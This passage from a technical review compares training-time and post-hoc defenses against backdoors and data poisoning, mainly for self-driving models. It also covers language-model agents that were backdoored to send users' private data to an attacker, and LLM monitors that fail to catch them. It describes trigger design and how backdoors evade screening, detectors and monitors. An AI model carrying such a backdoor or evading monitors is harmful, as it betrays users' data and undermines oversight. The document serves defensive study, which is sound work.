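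Both studies used preference examples about harmless behavior from the same public collection, so their results most likely differ because those examples contradict one backdoor much more than the other. In the June study, the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and the clean data directly trained them not to. In the October study, the backdoor concerned commands for particular file paths, and hardly anything in the clean data contradicted it. The way the studies count successes doesn't explain the difference, because the October backdoor was strong by either measure. The stage of training at which the attacker plants the backdoor also seems to matter. In the June study, a backdoor from poisoned preference pairs persisted through a further stage with a poisoned reward model, while one from poisoned refusal examples was mostly gone by then because a clean stage came in between.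 Neither study planted the same behavior in both pretraining and a later stage, so it is unclear how much the timing explains the difference between their results.

The image experiments fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on clean photographs of signs left most of the backdoors in *Neural Cleanse* nearly intact, because such photographs don't contradict a rule about stickers. Training on images with the reconstructed patch and correct labels worked because it did contradict the rule. A driving team therefore can't count on a clean final stage to remove a backdoor unless its data includes the trigger, or something the model treats as the trigger, with the correct label.

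### Backdoors that no test can find

Every detection method described so far looks for a trace that backdoors usually leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors leave no trace a defender could find with a realistic amount of computing.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first describes a backdoor based on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden component to an ordinary classifier that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input to include a signature and make the model give the answer they want. Without the key, finding even one such input would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Querying the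 model should therefore not reveal the backdoor, however many test images are used. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the component that checks signatures.

The second construction hides the backdoor from people who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker draws those numbers from a special distribution instead of the normal one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can tell the two distributions apart, but the attacker knows a secret direction in which small changes to the input alter the network's output.

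Both constructions assume an attacker who controls training. In the second, the training data can be clean, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. A data supplier can change samples but not the random numbers or the structure of the network. The theorem therefore does not prove that a backdoor planted through data poisoning alone is undetectable, but it does mean that no scan can certify a downloaded model as clean against every possible attacker.

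*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without first finding it. The defender avoids querying the model on the suspicious input directly. In a simplified version, suppose the correct answers follow a linear function, so the value at any point x equals the average of the values at x + r and x − r. The defender chooses a random r, queries the model at those two points and averages the answers. Each point looks random on its own, so the attacker's carefully prepared input never reaches the model. Repeating this with other random choices of r makes occasional errors unlikely to affect the result.

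The defense works without access to the weights and against backdoors that nobody can detect. However, the correct answers must be close to a function with a known and suitably simple form, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Whether a photograph shows a stop sign is not a simple function of its pixel values, so these proofs don't extend to models that interpret images from a car's camera.

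## Choosing between training-time and post-hoc defenses

Neither kind of defense offers a guarantee strong enough for a camera model, so a team has to choose based on arguments and experiments. The arguments for defending during training are good, but the direct evidence that it works better is weaker, partly because few studies test both kinds of defense against the same attacks.

### The case for training-time defense

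A team that trains its own model can change the data, the loss and the training schedule, and an attacker who only supplies data can't react to those changes. Wei, Zha and Wu (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, call this the defender's "home field" advantage. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) says that training-time defenses perform better because they assume a stronger defender. If so, they should outperform post-hoc defenses in a fair comparison, and only matching them should count as a poor result.

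#### The defender still holds the poisoned samples

A team with the training dataset has evidence of the attack. If it finds the poisoned samples, it learns what the trigger looks like, what the attacker wanted and which supplier to stop using.

The retraining test by Min and colleagues shows how useful the real samples are. They trained repaired image classifiers for five more passes on 1,000 images, a few of them poisoned. They used less than 1% as many poisoned images as the original attack, which would be fewer than 25 if the attacker had poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10.

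Two of the best ordinary repairs failed this test, with the attack success rate (ASR) returning to about 82% and 85% on average. The ASR stayed low after exact purification, which fine-tunes the model on the actual poisoned images with correct labels.

Min and colleagues call exact purification impractical because a defender doesn't normally have the trigger. But a team that kept its training data might recover samples containing the trigger, and those samples also make a later repair much more effective. The argument therefore supports keeping the data at least as much as it supports defending during training.

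The team still has to find the poisoned samples. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) criticizes screening methods that train an ordinary model on the suspect data and rely on the poisoned samples standing out. These methods let the attack run as its designer planned, even though the defender could interfere.

Confusion training detects poisoned samples by adding batches of trusted clean images with random labels during training. The random labels keep the model from learning the link between an image's real content and its label, but it still learns the link between the trigger and the attacker's label because the clean images don't contain the trigger. Any training sample whose given label the model still predicts is therefore suspect. A team that has only a finished model can't use this method.

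#### Prevention avoids guessing the trigger

Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, so it can miss other kinds of trigger. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) can be used without knowing what the trigger looks like.

Most training-time defenses rely on assumptions about how the model learns, and Wei and colleagues point out that sophisticated attacks can break those assumptions. Their own method, the Proactive Defensive Backdoor (PDB), makes no specific assumption about the attack, but it needs a small, trusted set of clean data, and the developer's trigger has to override the attacker's whenever both are present.

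The weakest argument for training-time defenses is that they don't require guessing the trigger pattern, because they mostly replace that guess with another. Several post-hoc methods, including pruning and plain fine-tuning, don't require guessing the pattern either.

#### No damaged model needs repair

A model that never learned the attacker's rule contains no trace of it that a few poisoned images could reactivate. An experiment by Min and colleagues supports this. Clean models kept a low ASR after the same extra training that restored the backdoor in models repaired by ordinary methods.

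However, the experiment included no models from robust training, and some of those may be closer to a repaired model than to a clean one. ABL, for example, deliberately lets the model learn the backdoor for most of training and then makes the model unlearn it. The argument fits methods that screen the data and then train the final model from scratch on what is left, such as coreset selection, but only if the screening removed enough poison.

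### The case for post-hoc defense

#### It works without the data

Many organizations never see the data behind the models they use, which is why IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a program called TrojAI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, explain that the program focused on finished models because buyers get them from vendors and public repositories, with little or no view of how they were trained. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) goes further and calls defenses that work only during pretraining inefficient, since attacks on later stages or through models users can't inspect are more common and realistic.

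This argument settles the choice for a buyer of finished models. For a driving team that trains on purchased images, it applies to the base model the team downloaded, but it doesn't justify leaving the images unchecked.

#### It costs less than retraining

Min and colleagues wrote in 2024 that robust training often reduces a model's accuracy and can require so many more resources that it becomes impractical at large scale. Repairing a model after training needs only a little clean data and a short run. Reese and colleagues add that discarding a valuable model because it contains a backdoor is often impractical, which is why TrojAI took up repair in its second phase.

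This argument for post-hoc defense was strong when training-time defense took 12 to 39 times as long as ordinary training. It is weaker now that coreset selection takes about as long as ordinary training, but it still holds for a model that already exists, because repairing the model takes far less computing than retraining it.

Some post-hoc defenses also add computing time when the model is used rather than during training. *TimeGuard* (2026) reports tests of input filters on models that forecast numbers, as a car's trajectory predictor does. On one dataset, processing 200 samples took 2.5 seconds without a filter and 278 seconds with STRIP, the filter that blends each input with clean ones. Despite the extra time, STRIP did little or no better than guessing. It scored 0.52 against one attack and 0.50 against another, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection.

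#### An independent party can do it

A supplier that won't show anyone its dataset may still let a laboratory test its model. In TrojAI, which worked somewhat like this, research teams submitted backdoor detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models and published the scores. The rounds began with image classifiers and later covered object detectors, malware detectors and language models. Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a dedicated testing team or certification body for AI models in critical systems.

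Their findings also show that a certificate could guarantee little. Statistical checks of the weights were fast but became much less effective on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it took much more computation. A detector that worked in one domain often failed in another. Clean models also had accidental weaknesses that behave like planted backdoors, so a positive result doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. After repairing a model, defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

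An outside laboratory could screen a training dataset as well as test a finished model, if the supplier agreed. The need for independent checks favors post-hoc defense mainly because suppliers share models more readily than data.

### The November 2025 review

The broadest attempt to compare training-time and post-hoc defenses is a review by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*. They read 183 papers on backdoor defenses published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. Nearly 60% of the defenses work after training and 33% work during it. Few work only before training or combine stages.

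These shares reflect what researchers choose to study and don't measure how well the defenses work. The review also found that researchers had tested 73% of the defenses only on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and had tested 58% against an attacker who knew about the defense. About 5% of the papers reported running time.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments. They tested 16 defenses against five attacks on three image datasets and four types of network, with 0.5% to 20% of the data poisoned and also with clean data. They kept every defense at the default settings in its published code. The successful runs alone took more than 170 days of computing.

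The table shows results for six of the defenses at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over attacks and networks. I-BAU is a post-hoc repair that searches for possible triggers and trains the model to ignore them. CBD is the causal method of robust training.

| Defense | Kind | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, ImageNet | Clean accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB | Robust training | 22.0% | 62.2% | No result | No result |
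| CBD | Robust training | 13.2% | 46.4% | 58.9% | 30.5% |
| NAD | Post-hoc | 20.5% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | Post-hoc | 25.9% | 38.6% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Meta-Sift | Data screening | 47.5% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| Spectral signatures | Data screening | 79.6% | 55.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |

Averaged over the poisoning rates, the attacks that worked at all succeeded about 75% of the time on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet when no defense was used. Undefended models trained on clean data averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

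On CIFAR-100, the best training-time defense, PDB, left an ASR of 22.0%. The best post-hoc defense, NAD, which retrains a model to match the attention maps of a fine-tuned copy, left 20.5%. The 1.5-point gap is too small to show that NAD is better, because the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defenses when Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times.

Neither result is good enough for a car. The attacks still worked about one time in five, and clean accuracy was about 18 points below that of an undefended model trained on clean data. But the tie weakens the argument that controlling training gives the defender an advantage, because the defender has that control with PDB and not with NAD. Abad and colleagues write that the field's preference for post-hoc defense neglects more effective stages, but their own CIFAR-100 results don't show that other stages are more effective.

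The averages also obscure large differences between attacks. PDB and NAD both held ASR to 1% or less for simple local or overlaid triggers, but did much worse against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Narcissus probably also explains why PDB's average ASR was higher at a 1% poisoning rate (36.7%) than at 5% (22.0%). A clean-label attacker can only poison images of the target class, and one class is just 1% of CIFAR-100, so the 5% averages exclude Narcissus. A team worried about staged scenes with correct labels would therefore overestimate both defenses if it relied on those averages.

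Trap and Replace, another robust-training method, gave the most usable result against Narcissus. It confines the backdoor to a small part of the network and replaces that part. The attack success rate after this defense was 22%, and clean accuracy was 53%.

#### What happened on ImageNet

ImageNet has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, which makes it the closest of the three datasets to the scale of real driving data. Only Meta-Sift, which picks out samples that are almost certainly clean, both stopped the attacks and kept the model accurate. NAD's 0.1% accuracy is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, so its ASR of 50% isn't meaningful. PDB has no ImageNet score because it was one of three defenses that didn't finish within ten hours, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have worked with more time.

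Not all screening methods work at scale, as spectral signatures failed on both datasets. Meta-Sift itself ruined the CIFAR-100 models, whose accuracy was only 12.6% even without poisoning.

Abad and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Meta-Sift keeps only a small part of a dataset, but that can't fully explain it. Keeping 5% of CIFAR-100 leaves 25 images per class, too few to train a good model from scratch, but keeping 5% of ImageNet leaves only about 64. The ImageNet models may have started from pretrained weights and needed little new data, or the default settings may have suited one dataset and not the other.

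Every result in the table depends on the defenses' default settings. Abad and colleagues chose these as the only fair option and acknowledge that this probably underestimates several defenses. A carmaker would tune a method before using it, but it wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't tune against the real attack. A result that depends on perfect settings is therefore of little use either.

The review tested only 16 of the 183 defenses, and only on image classifiers. The most promising robust-training methods, coreset selection and decoy shortcuts, came out in 2026. The evidence suggests that whether a defense is applied during or after training is a poor predictor of its success, and that a good score on one dataset is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

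### Comparisons on language models

Developers often download a language model and then fine-tune it on data from elsewhere, which exposes them to backdoors at several points.

#### Malice in Agentland

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents, which are language models that use tools or browse the web. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent a user's private information to the attacker. In a customer-service test, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000 clean ones, but never with 40. The poisoned agents did their normal work about as well as clean ones.

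The researchers then tried defenses at several stages. To screen the training data, they ran it through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. The best of them caught 7.8% of the poisoned customer-service examples. It also wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, mostly because the tasks involve addresses and card numbers.

One guardrail did better when hidden instructions on a web page tricked the agent collecting the training data. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples without a false alarm. It would still have missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and in another test 225 were enough to make a web backdoor start working.

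This is a poor result for content filters, but it is weak evidence about data screening in general, because Boisvert and colleagues didn't try methods built to find poison, such as those that track each sample's loss. Sending information to a web address looks harmless out of context, so a filter for harmful content would not be expected to flag it.

Clean fine-tuning didn't help when the base model already had a backdoor. The attack success rate was still above 90% in the customer-service test and 100% in the web test after training on thousands of clean examples. But the base models had learned from data that was 25% to 50% poisoned, far more than a data supplier could easily insert unnoticed, so this result may overstate how hard an ordinary backdoor is to remove.

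A post-hoc detector called Watch the Weights caught every attack on these models, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless customer-service tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. Because it flagged nearly everything, its perfect catch rate doesn't show that it can tell attacks from normal activity. The researchers attribute the false alarms to differences between the real tasks and the examples of normal activity used to set up the detector. A self-driving car team could make the same mistake by setting up a detector on sunny highway footage and using it in a snowy city.

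The last defense was a second language model that monitored the agent, judging each action as the agent took it. As the monitor, GPT-5 mini caught every attack in the web test with no false alarms. In the customer-service test, it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless cases. Newer models may judge better, but these results suggest that a monitor's success in one setting is not enough reason to trust it in another.

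#### The same defense at both stages

Most comparisons of training-time and post-hoc defenses use completely different methods, so it is hard to tell whether the stage or the method made the difference. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, June 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the stage by testing training-time and post-hoc versions of the same method.

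Researchers have found that different backdoors with the same goal change a language model's internal activity in similar ways. A defender can therefore plant a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger and the same goal as the backdoor they fear, then train the model to behave properly when the dummy trigger appears. If the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, removing the dummy also disables the attacker's backdoor.

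In the training-time version, the developer mixes 200 dummy examples into the fine-tuning data and removes the dummy afterward. The fine-tuning data here held 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones. In the post-hoc version, the defender receives the poisoned model, plants the dummy in it, and then removes the dummy.

The feared backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. The table averages results over three kinds of trigger: inserted words, a writing style and a sentence structure. Another language model scored the quality of ordinary answers from 0 to 10.

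| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR, training-time | ASR, post-hoc | Quality, no defense | Quality, training-time | Quality, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 5.18 | 5.56 | 5.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 5.14 | 5.54 | 5.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 4.60 | 4.61 | 4.08 |

Both versions nearly eliminated the backdoor. Each ASR comes from 99 test prompts per trigger, so the versions differ by only a few answers. The training-time version left the models with better answers in all nine combinations of model and trigger, probably in part because its developer plants the dummy among thousands of ordinary examples, while the post-hoc defender trains the model on a small, narrow set.

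That is a modest point in favor of training-time defense. Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment once, and their training-time version lets the model learn the backdoor before removing it. The experiments therefore test when to start removing a backdoor more than whether to prevent the model from learning it.

The method's main weakness is that the defender must know what the attacker wants. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users and the real one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the real one. A driving team can list obvious goals, such as missing a pedestrian or bending a lane, but each might need its own dummy, and the attacker may have a goal the team didn't list. The researchers also didn't test an adaptive attack, which might use a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

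### Deciding by what the team holds

Neither training-time nor post-hoc defenses are reliably better, so the choice depends mostly on what a team has access to. Abad and colleagues note that a customer of a closed training service may be able to use the resulting model only as it is, and that someone who downloads a pretrained model can't screen its training data.

| What the team holds | What it can do | What it can't do | Where to start |
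|---|---|---|---|
| The data and control of training | Screen the data, train robustly, inspect the model, and retrain without a bad source | Prove that no backdoor remains | Screen, train from scratch with a robust method, then inspect the finished model |
| A bought model with its weights | Search for triggers, repair the weights, filter inputs | Screen the training data, or retrain without the poison | Get an independent inspection, and repair with trusted clean data if it finds something |
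| A bought base model and its own fine-tuning data | Inspect the base model, screen its own data, and inspect again after fine-tuning | Screen the base model's data, or count on clean fine-tuning to remove an old backdoor | Treat the base model and the new data as separate risks, with a defense for each |
| Its own dataset and an outside training service | Screen the data before sending it, filter inputs, and inspect the weights if the service returns them | Change the training, rule out tampering by the service, or repair a model it can only query | Screen first, and make access to the weights a condition of the contract |

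If the team this report follows trains from scratch, the first row applies. If it starts from a downloaded network, as many teams do, the third row applies, and even perfect screening of its own images would not remove a backdoor already in that network.

#### When to combine defenses

Reese and colleagues recommend defense in depth, meaning several safeguards at different stages. How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose robust training stops 90 of 100 attacks and a later inspection catches 70% of all attacks. If their failures are unrelated, three attacks get through. If every attack that gets past the training also gets past the inspection, all ten get through and the inspection adds nothing.

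In one review, Narcissus was hard for PDB and NAD to defend against, and it also evaded three detectors that inspect finished models. A team should therefore pair defenses that rely on different assumptions. For example, provenance records and a screen based on loss curves make a better pair than two screens that look for clusters.

Some defenses may also work against each other when combined. A model defended with PDB relies on a backdoor that its own developer planted, and fine-tuning meant to weaken an attacker's backdoor could weaken that one too. The team would have to test PDB and fine-tuning together.

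Every model is worth inspecting for a backdoor, but repair can reduce accuracy even when there is none. On CIFAR-100 with no poisoned data, models repaired with NAD averaged 68% accuracy, about 12 points below the undefended average. In a car, a loss like that would affect every drive, so a team should have some evidence of a backdoor before repairing the model.

If a team finds such evidence and still has its training data, it should re-examine that data. It can use the reconstructed trigger or the suspicious class to narrow the search, and its records to find what else came from the same source. It can then remove those samples and retrain from a trusted starting point. If there is no time for that, it can fine-tune on the recovered samples with correct labels, a repair that held up in the retraining test by Min and colleagues.

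## Testing a defended driving model before release

A team still has to test whether its chosen defenses work on its own model, because results from image classifiers aren't enough to show this. Researchers have tried defenses on only a few driving tasks, and the outcomes range from a mathematical guarantee to no effect.

### Cruise control, where a proof is possible

Engineers can use recorded drives to tune a car's controller, the software that steers and brakes, so poisoned recordings can plant a backdoor in it. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes the first attack of this kind.

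They attacked two standard controllers, both very small. In cruise control, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) has four numbers to tune:

**acceleration = k₁ × gap error + k₂ × relative speed + k₃ × own acceleration + k₄ × accumulated gap error**

The other, PID, has three. It responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

The attacker slightly alters some of the recorded values so that the tuned controller overreacts to disturbances at one frequency and otherwise behaves normally. In a lane-keeping test, the attacker changed 10% of the values by at most a thousandth of the largest value in the data. This raised the controller's largest amplification of a disturbance from 1 to 2.5. The attacker needs a model of the car's dynamics and has to know the tuning method, which an ordinary data supplier might not know.

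The backdoor's trigger is the way another car drives. In the CARLA simulator, the attacker's car speeds up and slows down ahead of an innocent car, which copies this pattern. The victim's car follows the innocent car and runs into it.

| Attacker's maximum acceleration | Crashes, backdoored PID | Crashes, backdoored LQR | Crashes, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–3 m/s² | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| 3.5–5 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 0% |

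The 100% crash rate therefore depends on fairly hard acceleration and braking. The experiment is convincing because the same maneuvers never caused a crash without the backdoor (last column). In tests with small robot cars, 50% to 100% of the attacks caused a collision when the model had the backdoor, and none did without it.

Burbano and colleagues then checked whether a standard safety test would have found the backdoor. They ran Acero, a program that searches for dangerous maneuvers by other cars, 30 times on each backdoored controller. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the LQR controller. Acero picks the action at every step that brings the cars closest to a collision, but this trigger requires the gap between the cars to grow first.

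#### Limiting the amplification

The first defense was regularization, which penalizes large values during tuning. The table shows the largest amplification of any rhythm, converted from decibels, at the best setting found.

| Task | Controller | Poisoned data, no defense | Poisoned data, regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control | LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping | PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
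| Lane keeping | LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

For PID, the penalty applies directly to the controller's parameters, so a heavy penalty pushes them toward zero. For LQR, it applies to intermediate quantities, and the final controller can still sharply amplify one frequency.

The second defense, robust optimization, limits the amplification directly:

**minimize the normal driving cost, subject to amplification < γ for every dataset within ε of the recorded one**

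If the attacker changed no value by more than ε, the clean data lies within ε of the poisoned data, although the team doesn't know where. A controller that meets the limit γ for every dataset in that range therefore meets it for the clean data, and so for the real car.

The range contains infinitely many datasets, so a program can't check them one by one. A result from control theory, the matrix S-lemma, replaces the separate checks with a single matrix inequality that standard software can solve. A solution proves that no frequency is amplified by γ or more, whichever values the attacker changed.

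In a simplified case where the disturbance and the response are both distances, an amplification of 5.2 turns a 2-meter oscillation into one of about 10 meters. With γ at 1.5, the response stays below 3 meters.

In the cruise-control test, the defended LQR controller responded to disturbances almost exactly as an unpoisoned one did. Burbano and colleagues also report that they ran several simulations, without saying how many, and that the attacker could not cause a crash in them. The proof covers only LQR and treats the car's dynamics as linear. It does not hold if the attacker changes values by more than ε. A strong enough disturbance could also still cause a crash.

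### Why the proof doesn't extend to cameras

This is the strongest case for training-time defense in driving, but it relies on a controller with only a few parameters and a simple equation for how the car moves. A perception network has millions of weights, and training adjusts them over many thousands of steps, each depending on the last. It is also not obvious what "amplification" would mean for a sticker that stops the network from detecting a pedestrian.

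Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) show in *Abstract Gradient Training* how quickly the computation required grows. Their method calculates a region containing every set of weights that training could produce, given a limit on what the attacker changes. If the model's answer is the same throughout the region, an attacker within that limit can't have altered it.

They tested it on a model with ten weights and 128 training points, where the attacker could flip one label. The tightest bounds took 54 minutes to compute. A fast approximation took two seconds, but its bounds were 22 times as wide, and wide bounds rarely prove anything useful. For larger problems, they used only the fast version. In one of these, predicting a steering angle from camera images, they fine-tuned only the network's last layers and let the attacker change only labels. Even with these restrictions, the bounds loosened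 as the number of poisoned samples grew.

### Two passing cars as a trigger

Without a proof, a team has to rely on experiments, and training-time defenses did badly in their most realistic test on a driving task. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that learn to drive from recorded trips, each scored for how well it went. The attacker is a malicious annotation vendor who can change the recordings and scores but cannot control training.

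In the main experiment, two cars pass the victim at once, one on each side, and the victim suddenly turns left or brakes. The attacker poisoned 10% of the data and added an equal number of harmless examples that resemble the trigger, such as a single car passing, so that the victim would learn to react only to the exact maneuver.

The researchers tried two defenses. Trajectory smoothing averages the recorded driving commands over three consecutive steps to weaken any sudden planted action. Differentially private training clips large weight updates and adds noise, similar to the defense that barely helped the trajectory predictors. The table shows the share of triggered trips in which the car failed to reach its destination safely, at three levels of difficulty.

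| Planted action | No defense | Smoothing | Differentially private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden braking | 100% | 21–31% | 100% |
| Sudden left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even an unpoisoned agent failed on 18% to 23% of trips on the two harder levels. Smoothing worked fairly well against braking. It prevented no failures from the left turn, though the car got somewhat farther before failing. Chen and colleagues suggest that a turn combines steering and speed in a way that smoothing doesn't break up. Another likely reason is that half-strength braking only slows the car, while a half-strength left turn still takes it off the road.

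The private training failed, they argue, because the poisoned samples did not produce unusually large weight updates, so there was little to clip. The mathematics of differential privacy also offers little hope at this poisoning rate. In its simplest form, it guarantees that replacing one sample changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε here measures privacy. For k samples the guarantee weakens:

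**largest change in probability = e^(k × ε)**

With ε = 0.01, one poisoned sample can change a probability by about 1%, but a thousand can change it by a factor of up to 22,000, so this ε gives no protection against that many.

Training only on trips with good safety records didn't prevent the backdoor either. The agent still failed on 71% to 92% of triggered trips, because the poisoned trips also had good safety records.

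Chen and colleagues did not report how the two main defenses affected driving when the trigger was absent. They also gave the agents positions and distances calculated by the simulator instead of raw sensor data, so the experiment did not test perception.

The double pass that serves as the trigger made up about 0.13% of all passes in recorded US traffic. This has been cited as evidence that the trigger is rare, but it isn't very rare for a fleet. If 1,000 cars were each passed 20 times a day, the maneuver would occur by accident about 26 times a day. Testers would need about 2,300 passes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

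### Repairing a driving language model

*Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) considers a carmaker that gets a finished vision-language model from a dishonest supplier. The paper's attack, BadVLMDriver, makes the model recommend sudden braking or acceleration when an everyday object appears in the image. When tested on 100 real photographs of people holding a red balloon, the model recommended accelerating 92% of the time.

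The supplier controlled training, so the researchers tested only a repair made after it. They took a model whose backdoor was triggered by a football and fine-tuned it on clean images from a car's rear camera. Before the repair, the attack success rate was 71% for braking and 65% for acceleration. It generally fell as they added clean samples, dropping to as low as zero with 3,000.

This is better than what clean fine-tuning achieved on the traffic-sign classifiers, possibly because the attacker had also planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, with 3,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples, so the repair was similar in scale to the attack.

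Ni and colleagues consider the repair impractical for companies that depend on outside models, because it takes almost as much work as fine-tuning a clean model. That objection seems weak for a carmaker, since writing and checking 3,000 safe answers at two minutes each would take 100 hours. A bigger concern is that the researchers tested only one trigger on one model. They also did not report the repaired model's general performance or whether a little more poisoned data would bring the backdoor back.

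Newer repair methods are designed to change less of the model. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses clean data to find and repair individual channels in the layer that connects the image and language parts. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) removes certain directions from the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights. This cut the ASR to 0% on one common model, but the test used general photographs, not driving scenes.

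### Robust training for forecasts

Many defenses built for classifiers don't work on models that output numbers, such as a car's prediction model. *TimeGuard* (May 2026) reports tests of 13 defenses on models that forecast series such as traffic flow and weather, and gives two reasons for their failure.

A forecasting model reads many series, or channels, at once, and an attacker may poison only some of them (30% in the main tests). A defense that gives each sample a single score therefore mostly measures the clean channels. The loss on poisoned samples also became almost the same as on clean ones within a few passes through the data, so Anti-Backdoor Learning, which looks for samples with an unusually low loss, can't pick them out.

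The method proposed in the paper, also called TimeGuard, therefore decides separately for each channel which stretches of data to trust.

1. It trains a second model to run backward and reconstruct the past from the future. The attacker planted a rule that leads from trigger to false forecast, and that rule needn't work in reverse, so stretches that are hard to reconstruct are suspect.
2. It measures how closely each stretch resembles its nearest neighbors. Poisoned stretches share a trigger and a target, so they tend to be unusually alike.
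3. It starts training on the stretches that pass both tests.
4. It gradually adds more, up to half the data, choosing those with a low loss among the ones least like their neighbors.

The next table shows results against BackTime, an attack that adapts its trigger to each sample. PDB, in which developers plant their own backdoor, was the strongest earlier defense. A larger distance from the attacker's forecast is better.

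| Data | Clean error, no defense → TimeGuard | Distance from attacker's forecast, no defense | PDB | TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 17.6 → 18.0 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 |
| Weather | 10.8 → 10.7 | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 |
| Electricity | 1.11 → 1.27 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 |

TimeGuard did clearly better than PDB on the traffic data and, unlike PDB, doesn't need a trusted set of clean data. On the electricity data it was barely better than PDB, and its error on clean data was 14% higher than with no defense. Training took 1.58 times as long as usual. An attacker who knew the method and designed the poison to pass both tests reduced the distance on the traffic data from 39.3 to 30.6, which is still about twice the undefended figure.

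The distance can also rise because the model has become worse at everything, which the researchers call a "false win". They therefore use a score that subtracts the damage to clean forecasts:

**score = ½ × (1 + gain − damage)**

The gain is 1 minus the old distance divided by the new one, and the damage is the same calculation for the clean error. Negative values count as zero, so an undefended model scores 0.5. For traffic, the gain is 0.64 and the damage 0.02, giving a score of 0.81.

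Neither a low attack success rate (ASR) nor a high score shows that the model gives the right answer when the trigger is present. TimeGuard hasn't been tested on the paths of individual cars, so it is worth trying on a driving model but isn't yet a proven defense for one.

### The release test

A team can't measure the attack success rate of a backdoor it doesn't know about, but it can plant its own backdoors and check whether its defenses stop them. Ordinary validation doesn't include this test. *BadDreamer* (2026), for instance, assumes a developer who checks clean performance but doesn't exhaustively test rare triggered situations.

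1. **Plant known backdoors in a copy of the data.** They should resemble what a real supplier could do, at a rate that supplier could manage. For a driving model, that means at least one object with false labels, one staged scene with correct labels and one maneuver. The people who run the defenses shouldn't know what the triggers are. The team labels every planted sample and keeps the copy away from the real training data.
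2. **Run the whole defended pipeline on the copy.** This includes screening, training, inspection, any repair and the compression that the car's computer requires. The team also trains an undefended model on the same copy, because a low ASR means nothing if the backdoor would have failed anyway.
3. **Measure the ASR and normal driving.** The team also records whether the model does the right thing when the trigger is present, and it reports rare scenes separately from the average.
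4. **Repeat with an adaptive attack.** Someone who knows every defense and its settings designs new poison to get past them.
5. **Repeat with no planted attack.** This shows what the defenses cost when suppliers are honest. The resulting model is also the candidate for release.
6. **Test in closed-loop simulation.** Here the model's output steers the car.

The comparisons require at least five models:

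| Training data | Defended? | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Normal performance, and how often the trigger object confuses a model that never saw the planted poison |
| With planted backdoor | No | Whether the backdoor works |
| With planted backdoor | Yes | Whether the defenses stop it |
| With adaptive backdoor | Yes | Whether they stop an attacker who knows them |
| Original | Yes | What the defenses cost |

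Without the first row, which is easy to skip, a team can't tell a backdoor from an object that simply confuses the model. This problem made one of the LiDAR results hard to interpret.

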